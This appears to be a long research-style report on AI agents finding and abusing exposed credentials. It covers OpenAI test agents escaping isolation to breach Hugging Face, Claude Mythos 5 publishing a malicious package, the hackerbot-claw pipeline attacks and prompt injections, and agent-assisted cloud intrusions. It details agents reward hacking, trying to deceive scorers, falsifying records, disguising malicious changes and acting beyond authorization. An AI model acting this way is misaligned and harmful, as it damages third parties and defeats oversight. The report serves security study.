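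Published tests of agents finding and using exposed credentials are few and small. The most relevant one used ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives a language model hacking tools. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which agents then used inside the affected organisations. GitGuardian then catalogued about 45 such frameworks, counting variants, and found that only four came with a secret scanner. The others relied on general abilities such as running commands and reading web pages.

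GitGuardian's researchers tested whether those abilities were enough by giving a version of ARTEX without a scanner a simulated GitHub repository containing nine planted credentials. Some were in configuration files, and others were in old versions of the code or on side branches. Some prompts told the agent to look for secrets, and others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee, concludes that general abilities are enough. Antipov's Russian news report *ИИ больше не нужно учить взламывать. Он сам понимает, где искать пароли* (2026) describes a deleted Amazon key in a repository's history as an easy target for the AI.

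Nine planted credentials are enough to show that an agent can find credentials without a scanner, but too few to estimate how many it would miss in ordinary code. Scanners also already recover deleted keys from a repository's history, as Binarly did with the repositories it found inside images. GitGuardian warns in *Secrets Detection Vendors* (2026) that the choice of data, the rules for counting a match and the labelling method can each reverse the result of a comparison between scanners. A comparison between a scanner and an agent would have the same problem and would also have to include cost. For a first pass over millions of images, a scanner is almost certainly cheaper than a language model that reads every file.

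An agent that can tell what a credential opens may not notice that the credential, or whatever lies behind it, is a decoy. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of the agent ARTEX in an Amazon cloud environment where the company had planted decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them. ARTEX touched a decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and set up the environment itself, so real companies should not expect decoys to catch an agent every time.

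### A faster attack or a different one

Much of the evidence supports the view that agents have only sped up an old kind of attack. GitGuardian says the report on the Hugging Face breach could describe almost any breach of the past decade if the attacker's identity were left out. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including Salt Typhoon, that have used the ARTEX framework to "accelerate their existing workflows". Cornelißen finds no new step in the Baseten case, but he considers it new that the agent took all the steps in one run, without anyone's approval between steps.

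OpenAI says in its technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", but it also calls them a dramatic shift in what attackers can do. Both statements can be true if the methods stay the same while more people become able to use them. ARTEX, for instance, accepts a goal in plain language, so its user needs much less skill than the attack once required.

Speed matters less when a credential stays valid for a long time. Baseten's token had worked for more than three years, so an attacker who needed a week would have gained the same access as one who needed 25 minutes. For old credentials like this, the reduced effort of searching matters more. Few people would spend a week searching a company's forgotten registries on the chance of finding a key, but many might let an agent try for half an hour. Cornelißen similarly argues that finding weaknesses is becoming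 very easy while fixing them is not. Owners leave many credentials working for years, so there are still many for agents to find.

Speed matters more for credentials that expire within hours or are revoked soon after a leak. In the case Microsoft disclosed, an agent began taking data from a company's protected store of keys five minutes after it started searching GitHub. When a batch of its requests failed, it corrected them and succeeded about 28 seconds later, according to Help Net Security. Baseten's 17 hours would have been far too slow against such an attacker.

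The same article claims that the time between a leak and its first abuse is what has changed. The five minutes do not show this, because they run from the start of the agent's search, when the secret could already have been public for an hour or for several years. To measure the change, someone would have to publish fresh credentials at known times, record when agents first tried them, and compare the results with similar experiments from before 2025.

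The s1ngularity malware also published the credentials it stole, but no person had arranged the sharing on OpenAI's message board. Agents working on separate tasks came across one another's notes there and began to use them, so a token that one agent found could be used by others whose tasks had not led them to it.

AI agents can misuse exposed credentials without anyone intending an attack, which is the clearest difference from older attacks. The agent that used a stranger's token on 13 May was trying to find a data file. A secret scanner, by contrast, finds credentials because somebody has decided to look for them, and it logs in only to what its author specified. Owners of exposed credentials, who until recently mainly had to worry about thieves, now also have to consider anyone who gives a capable agent internet access and a task that it cannot finish by permitted means.

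Nearly all the evidence for this kind of accidental use comes from one developer's models, in training runs and tests that lacked the safeguards customers get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its consumer products. Accidental intrusions may therefore be much rarer in ordinary use. But the experiments measured attacks on infrastructure, and a model might more readily log in with a publicly exposed token, which is a smaller step.

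## How the Hugging Face intrusion spread from one worker to whole clusters

The user tokens that OpenAI's agents found on 10 July let them upload files to Hugging Face but did not give them access to the company's machines. The agents used software flaws to get into the first machines, then relied mostly on credentials, each of which helped them reach the next. Less than three days after finding the tokens, they had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private source repositories.

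Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from the victim's side, and OpenAI has published an account from its own records. All times are in UTC.

### From a dataset to the workers

After the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, they worked from a sandbox (an isolated space for running code) that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not compromised.

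Hugging Face runs programs called workers that open uploaded datasets, for example to show visitors the first few rows. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a worker return files from its own disk. At 04:38, a worker returned its settings, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's account, Hugging Face's restrictions on where a dataset could load data from failed because they covered only internet addresses and not files on the worker itself.

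The worker's settings contained working secrets, which the agents obtained before they had run any code on Hugging Face's machines. Within half an hour, agents had posted Hugging Face and cloud credentials to their message board. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol later used one of the posted credentials to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing models.

A second flaw, known as template injection, let the agents run commands. The software that read a dataset's settings treated some of the text as code and ran it without restrictions. OpenAI dates the first command to 16:07 the same day. The agents could now use whatever the worker could, including its service-account token and its connection to the dataset service's database.

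One agent then installed a small control program on the workers. The program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. As noze points out, traffic to well-known public services does not trigger alarms based on an address's reputation. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

### From one machine to cluster administration

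A container is supposed to be separate from the node it runs on, but Hugging Face's containers could reach a cloud service that issues temporary credentials to the node. The agents collected these credentials and could then act as the node. According to noze, the agents used the node's identity to request new service-account tokens. Hugging Face blocked containers from reaching the service only after the incident.

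A node's identity did not give access to everything, but Hugging Face had set other permissions too broadly. *Every credential was a read*, from the access-control software company Delinea, lists two weaknesses that Hugging Face acknowledged: a storage component had excessive permissions across the cluster, and an admission policy was missing. Such a policy can block containers that request dangerous privileges.

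According to noze, an agent created a pod at 19:53 with access to the node's file system, which gave it root, or full control of the machine. The agents then maintained self-restarting programs on eleven nodes. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one production node.

The agents were also collecting the cluster's Secrets. At 19:32 they found a private key for Hugging Face's source repositories. At 20:18 they found a key for its virtual private network (VPN), which connects approved devices to the internal network. By 21:06 they had confirmed that a token for the company's internal messaging platform worked.

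One of the Secrets contained a key for signing identity tokens. Hugging Face's systems accepted any token signed with this key, so the agents could make tokens instead of stealing them. Revoking a stolen token does not stop an intruder who can sign another, so the owner has to replace the signing key.

Late that evening, the agents used a worker's service-account token to read a connector's credential. The connector was part of the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to its clusters. Several clusters shared the connector, and a configuration error had given its account full administrator rights. Hugging Face, quoted by Delinea, said the stolen credential therefore gave cluster-admin rights "everywhere".

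OpenAI describes narrower access. It says the agents used the credential around midnight to list about 54 destinations and obtained "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to one cluster. Hugging Face is probably describing what the credential permitted, and OpenAI what the agents first did with it. OpenAI also says the agents soon did more than read. Early on 12 July, one created a pod with control of its host machine in a connected cluster, and another created a pod in a second connected cluster.

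OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one worker to administrative and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They may have had the necessary credential much sooner, because noze reports that they gained administrator access through the connector at 22:43 on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command.

### The VPN and the source code

Hugging Face also restricted access to its source repositories at the network level, which should have protected the code even if someone stole the repository key. But the cluster's Secrets also contained the VPN key, which the agents found 46 minutes after the repository key. Because both keys were stored in the cluster, a single intrusion could defeat both protections.

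According to noze, the agents connected a compromised node to the VPN on the evening of 11 July. The next day they connected the Modal sandbox, from which they could reach 181 devices. OpenAI says the VPN let them get around the restrictions on the source repositories. Just before 01:00 on 13 July, they downloaded the four private repositories, including the full history of at least one.

The agents could also write to the source code. They changed a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code) and triggered the build pipeline. The pipeline ran code that sent a signal out over the network, which showed that the agents could run code there too. The pull request's description, "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", made it look like routine maintenance. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach a release or a production system.

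The accounts conflict slightly. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised code changes or branches, although its own summary mentions the pull request. OpenAI says the agents did modify a repository, but that the branch with the change was later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained after the deletion. Both accounts support the narrower conclusion that no altered code reached users.

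### Scale and damage

Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first action was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's daily figures, 44 percent were on 11 July, the day the agents got into the workers. Another 28 percent were on the two days before, so the total includes a good deal of preparation outside Hugging Face.

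The count is also probably too low, because Hugging Face worked mainly from logs in the Modal sandbox and retrieved only some of them. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agents' encoding.

Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. The only customer records they read were operational data about searches on the dataset service. According to noze, the agents read the service's internal database but did not change it, and network records rule out bulk copying. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its container images and published packages were clean.

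But these assurances mainly cover customers and published software. The company itself lost private source code, database passwords, cloud keys and dozens of keys for outside services. Swarm traces reports that agents also searched Hugging Face's Slack messaging platform for information about their test.

"Accessed" also understates what the agents did with some of the data. They downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. They encrypted another private CyberGym archive and uploaded it to a public dataset in five parts. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI does not list the datasets involved, so it is unclear whether all of this data came from the five datasets Hugging Face reported.

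The attack had already slowed before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July, and the eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. The outside investigators who examined the agents' records could not establish why, but they suspect that some external process ended the runs. The intrusion might have gone further if the runs had continued. The agents that remained were still able to take the source code.

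### What the agents were trying to do

The fullest account of the agents' aims is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the agents' aims from their actions.

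OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found the shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran OpenAI's internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each ExploitGym task tells an agent to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours the agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags. They could then produce a correct flag without breaking into anything.

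The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained these flags, so they did not submit them. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, while others tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR understands that OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

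The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. An agent had noticed a restricted dataset on the site with records of another model's attempts at CyberGym, and asked on the board for a credential. The agents hoped the records would show how the scorer worked. A few also thought Hugging Face's machines might host part of the test, but METR could not find out why they thought so.

METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. The model labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labeled learning about the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main motive for about 30 percent.

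Hugging Face believes the entire intrusion was an attempt to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own". Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* also describes the target as the answer keys. OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats this as reward hacking, where a model earns a good score in a way its developers did not intend.

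METR's explanation is more convincing for most of the agents, because they could already produce the flags when they attacked. The two explanations overlap, since many agents wanted both kinds of information and records of earlier attempts could provide both. Even so, removing the answers from Hugging Face would probably not have removed the agents' reason to break in.

The accounts also differ on whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI says the group "successfully completed its objectives". METR found that, up to 13 July, the agents had not discovered a general way to deceive the scorer. They did get into Hugging Face and take data, but METR saw no sign that this achieved their purpose.

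Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Pursuing a better score does not fully explain this, since many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing a task so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to the improvised board.

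The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Agents occasionally acted on such doubts. One refused to take part, another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third stopped a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation. More often, the agents carried on. METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried to.

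### What the investigators could examine

The investigation's three members spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them about $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the internal research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

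OpenAI also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many of the passages. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also acknowledges that it was wary of discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

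METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach, and METR took some technical details of the attack from the two companies. Its report is much stronger evidence about the agents' motives than about which systems they reached. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its own findings, and Swarm traces independently found public evidence that agents had mapped Hugging Face's cluster, but neither was a full outside examination of Hugging Face's systems. The companies' accounts agree on most steps of the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed mistakes that it could have kept quiet.

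Agents had falsified results in at least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, by making it look as if a command had produced something it had not. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. The records were also incomplete, and METR estimates that they covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

Many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Its summary of the pull request that an agent had disguised as network diagnostics did not make clear that the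 request was malicious.

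## Tampering with registries, packages and build pipelines

Inside Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents mostly read and copied data, but they also made a change to a private source repository. If someone had merged that change, Hugging Face's pipeline could have delivered it to users.

Write access to a registry or pipeline usually matters more than read access because it lets an intruder choose what other computers run, not just see what the owner keeps in a registry. Nobody normally inspects software at the moment a cluster or pipeline fetches it, and the intruder needs no login for the computers that fetch it. The altered software runs there with the same permissions as the genuine software.

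An intruder who runs code in a build pipeline may be able to steal the pipeline's credentials and use them to alter a registry.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own records show agents tampering with an image and a package. Outsiders have had to infer how much an agent did in the attacks on pipelines.

### A substituted image at OpenAI

From 9 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used the leaked Organization 1 account to store responses from online services, along with more credentials and attack code meant for Hugging Face, its cloud accounts and Artifactory. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond the use of that one account.

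Agents also uploaded an image of their own to the Organization 1 account. OpenAI's copy of Artifactory fetched images from outside registries and cached them, so that test machines did not have to contact those registries themselves. On 9 July, an agent in a related run began exploiting a zero-day in how Artifactory filed these images. The flaw led Artifactory to fetch the agents' image but store it under the name of a trusted image from CyberGym, the hacking test. A machine that later requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version.

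The agent's exercise was to break into a target container. It tried to cheat by uploading its own image and substituting it for the target's, which would give it control of the container without a break-in. This would work only if OpenAI's test system created or restarted a target after the swap. OpenAI confirmed the upload and the substitution but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the image.

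Agents had administrator access to Artifactory at times that summer, so its logs are imperfect evidence of what happened there. But a container started from the substituted image would probably have left traces elsewhere too. On the published evidence, the agents could plan and carry out the substitution but gained nothing from it. OpenAI says the substitution played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

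On 13 July, the agents used the Organization 1 account to attack Artifactory again, this time with a Ruby package. Artifactory is supposed to store packages without running them, but another zero-day caused it to run code from this one while processing it. The agents gained control of the Artifactory service and took the key it used to sign administrators' tokens.

JFrog says it released a fix for all customers after OpenAI reported the flaws. Customers running their own copies had to upgrade, as they did for the flaw in Artifactory's build records. The image-cache flaw is CVE-2026-66384. AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists every version before 7.146.35 and some from 7.161.0 onwards as affected. OpenAI also removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had worked.

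In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relayed reports that attackers were exploiting a different Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329. It affected versions before 7.146.38, so customers who had installed the July fixes and stopped at 7.146.35 were still exposed and had to upgrade again.

### A malicious package from a test of Claude

Anyone can publish a Python package on PyPI under a name that nobody has taken. Claude Mythos 5 did this during one of the capture-the-flag exercises in which Claude had internet access by mistake.

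In the exercise, Claude found a made-up company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude concluded that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

The agent needed an e-mail address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the e-mail address. It tried to find money for a phone number, including by trying credentials for online payment services and looking for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free e-mail provider that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

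The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic security checks removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installed Python packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure, including a database.

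The 15 systems are probably a poor measure of the danger to ordinary developers. People outside the exercise had no obvious reason to install a package with that name, and Anthropic mentions that automated scanners were installing it. A malicious version of a popular package would have reached far more people in an hour. The security company's loss is more instructive because the company ran unknown packages on a system whose credentials gave access to other systems, so a package could do harm before the scan was finished.

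It is harder to tell how much of this the model understood. Early in the run, Claude reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then talked itself out of this concern because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the websites' identities and took the date on the systems, 2026, as a sign that they were staged. When scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

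Anthropic initially reported that Claude had believed the registry was simulated. It later withdrew this, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Claude more likely to admit possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same results one at a time, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

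These experiments make an honest mistake less plausible, though they do not show that Claude knew the truth and hid it. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models that acted harmfully had first said, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

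Anthropic has a record of the whole run and has published the transcript, so there is no doubt that Claude acted autonomously. Its access to the security company counts as an autonomous intrusion under this report's definition, even though Claude had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

### Pipelines that run strangers' code

Open-source projects let strangers propose changes, and many automatically run a pipeline on each proposal. GitHub can run these pipelines with the project's own permissions and secrets. This is reasonably safe for jobs like labelling a proposal. But if the job runs code from the proposal, or builds a command from text the stranger wrote, the stranger can control a process that holds the project's credentials.

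The s1ngularity attack on Nx in August 2025 began with this mistake. In *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, Strumpflohner explains that a job meant to check pull request titles could be made to run a title as a command. The attackers used this flaw to obtain a GitHub token, which had write access because Nx still had an old GitHub default. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023 but had left existing ones unchanged.

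The attackers used the token to alter a script on a side branch and start Nx's publishing job, which gave the script the project's npm token. They could then publish packages without using Nx's pipeline. Developers install Nx packages about 6 million times a week, and the malicious versions were available for four hours. These versions lacked the signed record of origin that genuine releases carried, which helped Nx work out that they had not come from its pipeline. However, npm installs packages even if they lack such a record.

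The AI tools that the malware used on developers' machines added little. Wiz examined a sample of the leaked data and found that about half the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of those to Google's Gemini. Many other searches covered only the folder that contained Nx.

The tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. The attackers rewrote their prompt several times during the attack, and Wiz links some of the refusals to a version that presented the search as an authorised security test.

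The consequences spread well beyond the developers who had installed the packages. The attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. Wiz found thousands more working credentials in those repositories.

Six months later, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched many projects for similar mistakes. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, it opened 16 pull requests and two issues in nine repositories, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of the monitoring company Datadog. Datadog and Microsoft were among the targets.

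Sharma (2026) gave the first detailed account in *hackerbot-claw*, written for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines. Sharma writes in one place that the attacker's code ran in "at least 4" of seven projects, and in another that it ran in at least six. The full report by Eilon Cohen of the security firm Pillar confirms only three.

Sharma and Cohen differ partly in what they accept as proof. Sharma infers that code ran at Microsoft because a step that should have taken milliseconds took 2 minutes 38 seconds. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) treats the same attempt as unconfirmed. Datadog, which is not among Cohen's three, has said that the attacker ran code in one of its pipelines, so the best-supported minimum is four.

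Awesome-go, a very popular list of software for the Go programming language, was one of the four. The account made six attempts there in 18 hours, and the last one sent an outside server a GitHub token with write access. Such tokens expire after about an hour, and Cohen could not establish whether anyone had used this one by then.

Datadog lost less because its permission settings stopped the pipeline from changing the main branch or moving version tags, and the pipeline held no critical secrets. Datadog's automated reviewer, which uses a language model to look for malicious changes, raised an alert about half a minute after the first pull request. The attacker's code failed to run properly on that attempt. The alert did not stop a second pull request from succeeding 18 minutes later, and two minutes after that the attacker had added a harmless change on a new branch. Datadog merged a fix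 about 11 hours after the first attempt.

### What happened to Trivy

The most serious damage was to Trivy, a security scanner that Aqua Security maintains and many companies run in their pipelines. Early on 28 February, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that got one of Trivy's pipelines to run altered code. Nineteen minutes later, somebody used a stolen Aqua token to change the project directly.

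Whoever held the token made the source repository private and deleted 97 releases. They also published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for a popular code editor. Like the Nx malware, the extension started AI tools on developers' machines with permission checks turned off and prompted them to collect credentials. It was available for about 34 hours, according to the blogger Robert. One version was meant to publish what it found in a new repository under the victim's name. Cohen found no such repository, so there is no sign that this version succeeded. The other was meant to send its findings through any channel it could find, which would be harder to trace.

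BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* gives good reason to think the token was stolen before hackerbot-claw's pull request, though Sharma and Cohen both think hackerbot-claw used that pull request to steal it. Another account, MegaGame10418, had exploited the same pipeline just after midnight on 27 February, about five hours before the hackerbot-claw campaign began. That account's collection address last received data nine minutes after the account uploaded its attack code, and BoostSecurity thinks the token was most likely in that data. A Trivy maintainer who studied the audit logs believes the same attacker was probably behind both accounts.

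The earlier attack needed no AI agent, and BoostSecurity describes it as a classic technique. If the token came from that attack, the worst damage in the campaign did not depend on an agent finding a way in.

Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March, an attacker used the remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on trivy-action, an add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines, and every tag on a second add-on.

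The tags were more dangerous than the new release because a pipeline that referred to trivy-action by one of the old version numbers now ran the attacker's code, even though its own settings had not changed. The code collected secrets before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* reports that more than 10,000 GitHub pipelines refer to this add-on. Not all of them will have run during those hours.

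Automation at Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs and Linux machines, spread the malicious release further. A bot that picks up new versions proposed Trivy 0.69.4 at 18:05 UTC, and Homebrew accepted it 91 minutes later without a person reviewing it. The release had passed automatic tests, which checked whether the program worked.

Aqua says it contained the attack about three hours after it began, but according to its own list of exposure times, the altered trivy-action was available until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub. The Apache Software Foundation's *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* describes the disruption to one large user of GitHub. Only a few of the foundation's projects used trivy-action, but while it investigated, the foundation disabled all the outside add-ons it had allowed on the basis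 that GitHub had verified their creators.

The malware in the March attack contained a label identifying it as a tool of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua considers this plausible but warns that the label could be false. BoostSecurity describes forged changes, stolen credentials and ordinary automation at this stage, but no AI agent. So although the March attack followed from the hackerbot-claw campaign, it is not evidence of what AI agents can do.

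### How autonomous hackerbot-claw was

Many early reports assumed the account was autonomous. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), a warning from the Linux Foundation's security project, described "an autonomous attack campaign" but gave no evidence of autonomy. Sharma relied on the account's profile, which described its method and listed recent successes. But an attacker can write anything in a profile, and may claim to be an autonomous AI to attract attention.

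Cohen looked for independent signs and found that the account uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying one project and sometimes opened and closed a test within a minute. This speed suggests automation, though not necessarily an AI agent.

The account also showed signs of human control. An automatic job updated its public profile, but someone had started the job by hand 10 times, in sessions that fit waking hours in the Americas. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the job's schedule changed from every 30 minutes to every five hours, perhaps so that the account would attract less notice. Cohen concludes that the attacker was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer", although the same article opens by calling it highly likely that the agent operated autonomously.

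At awesome-go, the account went from a first successful test to stealing the token in 11 minutes. Cohen cites this as a sign of machine speed and later as a decision made by the human operator. Both explanations fit, because either an agent or a person who was watching could have read the result and chosen the next step.

None of these accounts draws on the model's own records, so it is impossible to say whether the model chose most of the steps. Such records settled that question for OpenAI's agents and for Claude Mythos 5. AI was probably involved in preparing and adapting the attacks, but hackerbot-claw should not count as a confirmed autonomous intrusion.

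### Hostile text aimed at coding agents

The account also tried to make other people's agents act against their owners. Many projects now use a coding agent to review pull requests or sort problem reports, and the agent reads text that anyone can submit. The bot that sorted reports for Cline had followed an injected instruction earlier that month.

At a project called ambient-code, the attacker rewrote the file that holds the project's standing instructions for Claude, and the pipeline loaded the attacker's version from the pull request. The new instructions were to alter the project's front page and post a false approval. Claude identified the attack within 82 seconds, refused, and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with instructions written to look like ordinary project policy, and Claude refused those too.

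Cohen calls this the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack at the moment of execution, which gives the model slightly too much credit because there was a second defence. Letting any GitHub user start the review and giving the job permission to change code were serious mistakes, but Sharma notes that the pipeline restricted Claude's tools to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. Even if the instructions had fooled Claude, it could not have changed the front page.

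Datadog had a similar experience with the Claude agent that assigns incoming issues to teams. One hostile issue told it to label every open issue, and another told it to add the attacker to the list of people responsible for the code. The attacker had evidently read the agent's instructions, because the text referred to specific safeguards in them. Claude ignored both requests. Datadog found that a successful injection would not have exposed any sensitive secrets or let the attacker change the code.

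Four refusals out of four are encouraging, but they are a small sample from one campaign. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests, in which an attacker allowed 100 attempts had a 21.7 percent chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6, then a recent model. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4 percent after only ten attempts. An attacker can open another issue for free. More than 10,000 public GitHub pipelines were using Anthropic's coding add-on when Datadog published its account.

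## Cloud intrusions by attackers who use AI agents

Security firms have attributed several break-ins to cloud accounts to attackers who directed AI agents. As with hackerbot-claw, investigators could usually see what the intruder did to the victim's systems but not what a person had told the model. They are therefore more certain about which credentials the intruder took than about whether a person or the model decided to take them.

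### Eight minutes to an administrator's key

On 28 November 2025, attackers found working Amazon credentials in cloud storage that a company had left open to the public. The storage held data for AI models, and the attackers had been searching for storage with names typical of AI tools. Brucato and Clark, who work for the cloud security vendor Sysdig, reconstruct the attack from Amazon's log of activity in the victim's account in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026).

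The credentials belonged to a user who could read much of the account but could not administer it. The user could also change the code of small programs that Amazon runs on demand, and one of those programs had administrator rights. The attackers rewrote that program's code three times. They first targeted a user called adminGH, who had no administrator rights despite the name. A later version created a new key for an actual administrator, eight minutes after the attackers had taken the first credentials.

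Three minutes after that, they had an administrator account of their own. They then collected stored secrets, logs and internal files, and ran AI models at the victim's expense. They started a machine that cost almost $33 an hour and shut it down five minutes later, for no clear reason. By the time they lost access, after an hour and 51 minutes, they had used 19 identities.

### Two attacks through notebook servers

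Sysdig's next two cases began with a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. The flaw let anyone who could reach an unpatched server over the internet run commands on it without logging in.

On 10 May 2026, an attacker used the flaw to take two cloud credentials from a server, as Clark describes in *AI agent at the wheel* (2026). The attacker used these to fetch an SSH key from Amazon's service for storing secrets, then used the key to log in to a gateway to an internal network. A file on the gateway contained a database password. Less than two minutes after first logging in to the gateway, the attacker had copied the contents of the database.

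Clark puts the whole attack at under an hour, but his timeline covers 69 minutes, from 18:23 to 19:32. The attacker was active for only about 20 of those minutes, because the session on the notebook server ended 48 minutes before anyone used the stolen cloud credentials. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during this gap, although he also gives its length as four minutes. A person, rather than an AI agent, may well have moved the credentials.

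In the attack on 29 May, the attacker moved from the notebook to the machine it ran on. The notebook ran in a container with access to Docker's control interface. Anyone who can use this interface can start other containers, including ones that can read the host machine's entire disk. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker started such a container and took password hashes and an SSH key.

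The attacker also took the notebook's service-account token, which had permission to read the cluster's Secrets, and used it to collect database passwords, Amazon keys and an OpenAI key. The details Clark gives show the attacker reading the Secrets of one partition, though he calls this the cluster's entire Secret store. He does not say how long the attack took.

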